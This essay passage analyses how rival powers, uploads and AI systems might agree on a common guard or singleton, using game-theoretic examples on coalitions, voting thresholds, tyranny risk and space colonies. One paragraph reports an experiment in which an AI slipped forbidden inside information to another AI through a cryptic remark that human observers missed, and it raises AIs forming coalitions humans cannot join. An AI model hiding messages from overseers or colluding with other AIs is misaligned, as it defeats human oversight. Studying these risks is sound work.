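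Someone also has to pay for the guard. Suppose ten rivals are each asked to pay 1, and each unit of funding gives every rival extra safety worth 0.3. If all ten pay, each gains 3 for a cost of 1. But a rival that withholds its payment saves 1 and loses only 0.3, so none of them pays voluntarily. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* raises this problem for projects that many people value on moral grounds, and warns that a world of millions of independent polities could leave them unfunded. It favours spreading power widely under a government that can tax people to fund what they vote for. The rivals would have to solve the problem once by agreement, before the guard was strong enough to tax them.

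### When the prospect of a ruler starts the war

Even a plan for lasting peace can be dangerous to announce. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of a book on cooperation between humans and AI, warns of "first strike instabilities". If a nuclear-armed country comes to believe that a rival, human or machine, will soon be able to take over the world, it has an interest in destroying that rival first, even if the takeover is actually impossible.

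Such a strike would be preventive. Suppose B gets 50 from lasting peace and 45 from striking A now, and that *u* is the chance that A will otherwise become the sole ruler. If B would get nothing under A's rule, waiting is worth 50(1 − *u*), so B should strike once *u* is above 10 percent. If B would get 40 under A's rule, waiting is worth 50 − 10*u*, so B should strike only once *u* is above 50 percent. If B would get 45 or more, it never has a reason to strike. Generous terms could therefore prevent the war, but only if B believes that A will honour them when nobody can force it to.

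*The Singleton Paradox*, an article on military affairs, argues that an AI with central control could end war or set off a catastrophic one between those who have such a system and those trying to build one. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* predicts that nuclear-armed states that discover a rival's secret superintelligence project will respond with threats, sabotage or a preemptive attack. A jointly built guard is less alarming than a secret project because none of the states building it expects to be its victim, but a state left out of the agreement would have as much to fear from it as from a conqueror.

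The Foresight Institute would rather have no ruler. It proposes a world of many players, human and artificial, that deal with each other voluntarily and keep each other in check. Its model is the United States Constitution, which limits officials' powers and sets institutions against each other, accepting some inefficiency to avoid tyranny. The players would watch each other's physical weapons, and their computers would need security that holds no matter how intelligent the attacker is. As long as each player is small compared with the rest of the world, it gains more from the others' work than it could by force. According to the chapter, this arrangement could collapse if one entity grew to nearly the size of the rest of the world.

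### What would stop a coalition?

Several small players acting together could be as dangerous as one large one. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, 2008) studies when a ruling group will turn on some of its own members, and its argument also shows how a balance among rivals might hold. Suppose the rivals are almost equally strong, any group with more than half the total strength can destroy the rest, and nobody can make a binding promise to spare an ally later.

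With two rivals, the slightly stronger one destroys the other. With three, any two could destroy the third, but the weaker of the two would be the next victim, so it refuses to join and all three survive. With four, three of them can destroy the fourth and stop there, because three is stable. Groups of five or six also shrink to three. Seven is stable again, because any majority short of the whole group would have four, five or six members and would go on to destroy some of them. Those members can foresee this and refuse to join. The next stable number is 15. Ten rivals would not be safe, because seven of them could destroy the other three and then live in peace.

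The balance depends on the rivals staying nearly equal. If one of seven equal uploads doubled its computers every three weeks while the others stood still, it would be stronger than all six together in under eight weeks. The balance also depends on distrust among any rivals who might conspire. If four of the seven could read each other's code and bind themselves not to attack each other afterwards, they could safely destroy the other three. So the methods that would let rivals make a reliable peace treaty would also let some of them make a reliable pact against the rest.

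Such a pact might be hard to notice. The Foresight Institute describes an experiment by de Witt and colleagues in which an AI was forbidden to reveal inside information about Microsoft but allowed to discuss the weather. It answered a question about investing with a remark about clouds on the horizon. Human observers found the answer cryptic, but another AI understood the warning. The Foresight Institute also warns that AI agents might cooperate better than humans because they can make binding commitments. AIs could then form a coalition that humans couldn't join. A balance of many players therefore needs a way to stop pacts and runaway growth, and a body able to do that everywhere would have much of the power of a singleton.

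### Getting from many powers to one

Moving to a common power may be harder than living under one. John Locke thought it foolish to escape polecats and foxes by submitting to a lion, and rivals that hand over their weapons would risk the same mistake. In the earlier table, a guard with 45 percent of everyone's strength couldn't defeat all four members together. But if A sided with the guard, the two would have 67 units of strength against the other three members' 33.

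The members could require a vote before the guard uses force. With ten members, the choice of majority determines who can abuse it.

| Votes needed to use force | Members who could turn the guard on the rest | Members who could block action against a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 8 | 8 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 |

The two numbers in each row add up to 11, so every protection against a hostile majority makes it easier for a few members to shield a violator. A guard that followed fixed rules without a vote would avoid both problems, but the members couldn't correct it if they had written the rules badly. If they kept the power to switch it off, an aggressor would start by capturing the switch.

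The members must also agree on shares while their relative power is changing. In the earlier two-period example, A would win a war with probability 0.7 today but only 0.2 tomorrow. It attacked because B couldn't promise enough of tomorrow's prize. A guard that enforced permanent shares would remove the problem. If a war would destroy 10 percent of the prize, both sides would accept any fixed division that gave A between 63 and 73 percent.

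But the guard has to be working before the balance shifts. If the shift takes ten weeks and building the guard takes twelve, B can demand new terms before the guard is ready, when A can hope for only 18 to 28 percent. A can foresee this, so it still attacks today. B also has reason to prolong the talks. The rivals would do best to create the guard while nobody knows who will grow fastest, or to freeze growth until it is ready. A freeze, though, requires inspections that they may not yet be able to enforce.

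The worst outcome is a tyranny that keeps the peace permanently because nobody can escape it. Bostrom points out that when one state among many goes bad, others may overtake it, intervene, take in its people or serve as an example to reformers. A bad singleton would face none of these checks, and surveillance and mind control might let it suppress internal opposition for good. An uploaded tyrant could also survive death by restoring itself from backups, and guard against the mutinies that human tyrants sometimes face by staffing its police with loyal copies. *Singleton*, an essay on world government, therefore counts a stable global tyranny as an existential risk in its own right, although it predicts that a single government would reduce most other existential risks.

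Whether the bargain is worth it depends partly on how long it must last. Suppose the rivals face a 1 percent chance each year of a war that destroys them all. A guard would prevent the war but has a 20 percent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny at the start. If tyranny is as bad as destruction, the guard is the safer choice for anyone who looks more than about 22 years ahead. If the guard also has a 1 percent chance of turning tyrannical in every later year, it is never the safer choice. People who think a war would leave survivors able to rebuild should accept a guard only if the risk of tyranny is lower.

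*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* offers one person's estimates for states racing to build superintelligence. It gives a two-thirds chance that the leading project will try to dominate the others, and a one-quarter chance that such an attempt will avoid an existential catastrophe. It gives a one-third chance of an attempt to share power, which would have a three-quarters chance of avoiding catastrophe. These figures imply a 58 percent chance of catastrophe overall, mostly because racers neglect safety. The estimates favour agreement over conquest. But sharing power here includes one superintelligence that serves all the nuclear-armed states, and a treaty enforced by superintelligences whose compliance everyone can verify. Bostrom could call either a singleton, so the estimates are little help in judging whether one power is safer than many.

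### Colonies out of reach

Bostrom notes that a government of the Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within its reach. Phil Torres (2018), in *Space Colonization and Suffering Risks*, argues that such colonies could never have a common power over them. Natural selection and technology would turn their inhabitants into different species, with different cultures and perhaps different emotions. The colonies would have weapons able to destroy whole worlds and would know little about each other's intentions. A central government could not coordinate its police over the distances between them, and Torres doubts that deterrence would work either. Each colony would then have Hobbes's reason to strike first. Torres concludes that humanity should delay settling space.

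The signal delay is severe. The nearest star system is about 4.4 light years away, so a guard on Earth would learn of a violation there about 4.4 years late, and any force it sent would take at least as long to arrive. An upload that could break out of a treaty in eight days would have finished long before the force arrived. A guard would need its own forces stationed even on Mars, which a signal reaches in minutes.

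Milan Ćirković (2019), in *Space Colonization Remains the Only Long-Term Option for Humanity*, replied that Torres's Hobbesian picture is largely flawed, and that the greater danger is that such scepticism will delay or prevent a flourishing future in space. Distance also delays attacks. A missile travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take 44 years to cross 4.4 light years, and a victim that saw the launch would have almost 40 years' warning. At 99 percent of the speed of light, the warning shrinks to about 16 days. An upload running at 1,000 times human speed would experience those 16 days as about 44 years, enough to send copies of itself elsewhere but perhaps not to save its factories.

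A common power might not need a capital that issues orders. Every colony ship could carry inspectors copied from one saved state to enforce the same rules. Bostrom also counts as a singleton a moral code that spreads because its followers favour each other and punish violators, or a set of values that all advanced cultures come to share. Neither requires messages to arrive quickly. Software can check itself for copying errors, so colonies of uploads might diverge more slowly than Torres's biological settlers. But the inspectors would eventually be easy to fool if they never learned anything new, and learning might change their loyalties. Hanson expects such changes in the parts of any large system that adapt to local conditions.

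All these methods are easiest to set up before the first ships leave, while one authority can still inspect every ship. Bostrom sees another reason to agree early. In a model of Hanson's, colonists competing without a singleton use up much of the resources of space in a race to claim them. But a deadline also gives a rival that dislikes the terms a reason to launch a ship in secret, and the others a reason to destroy that ship before it is out of range.
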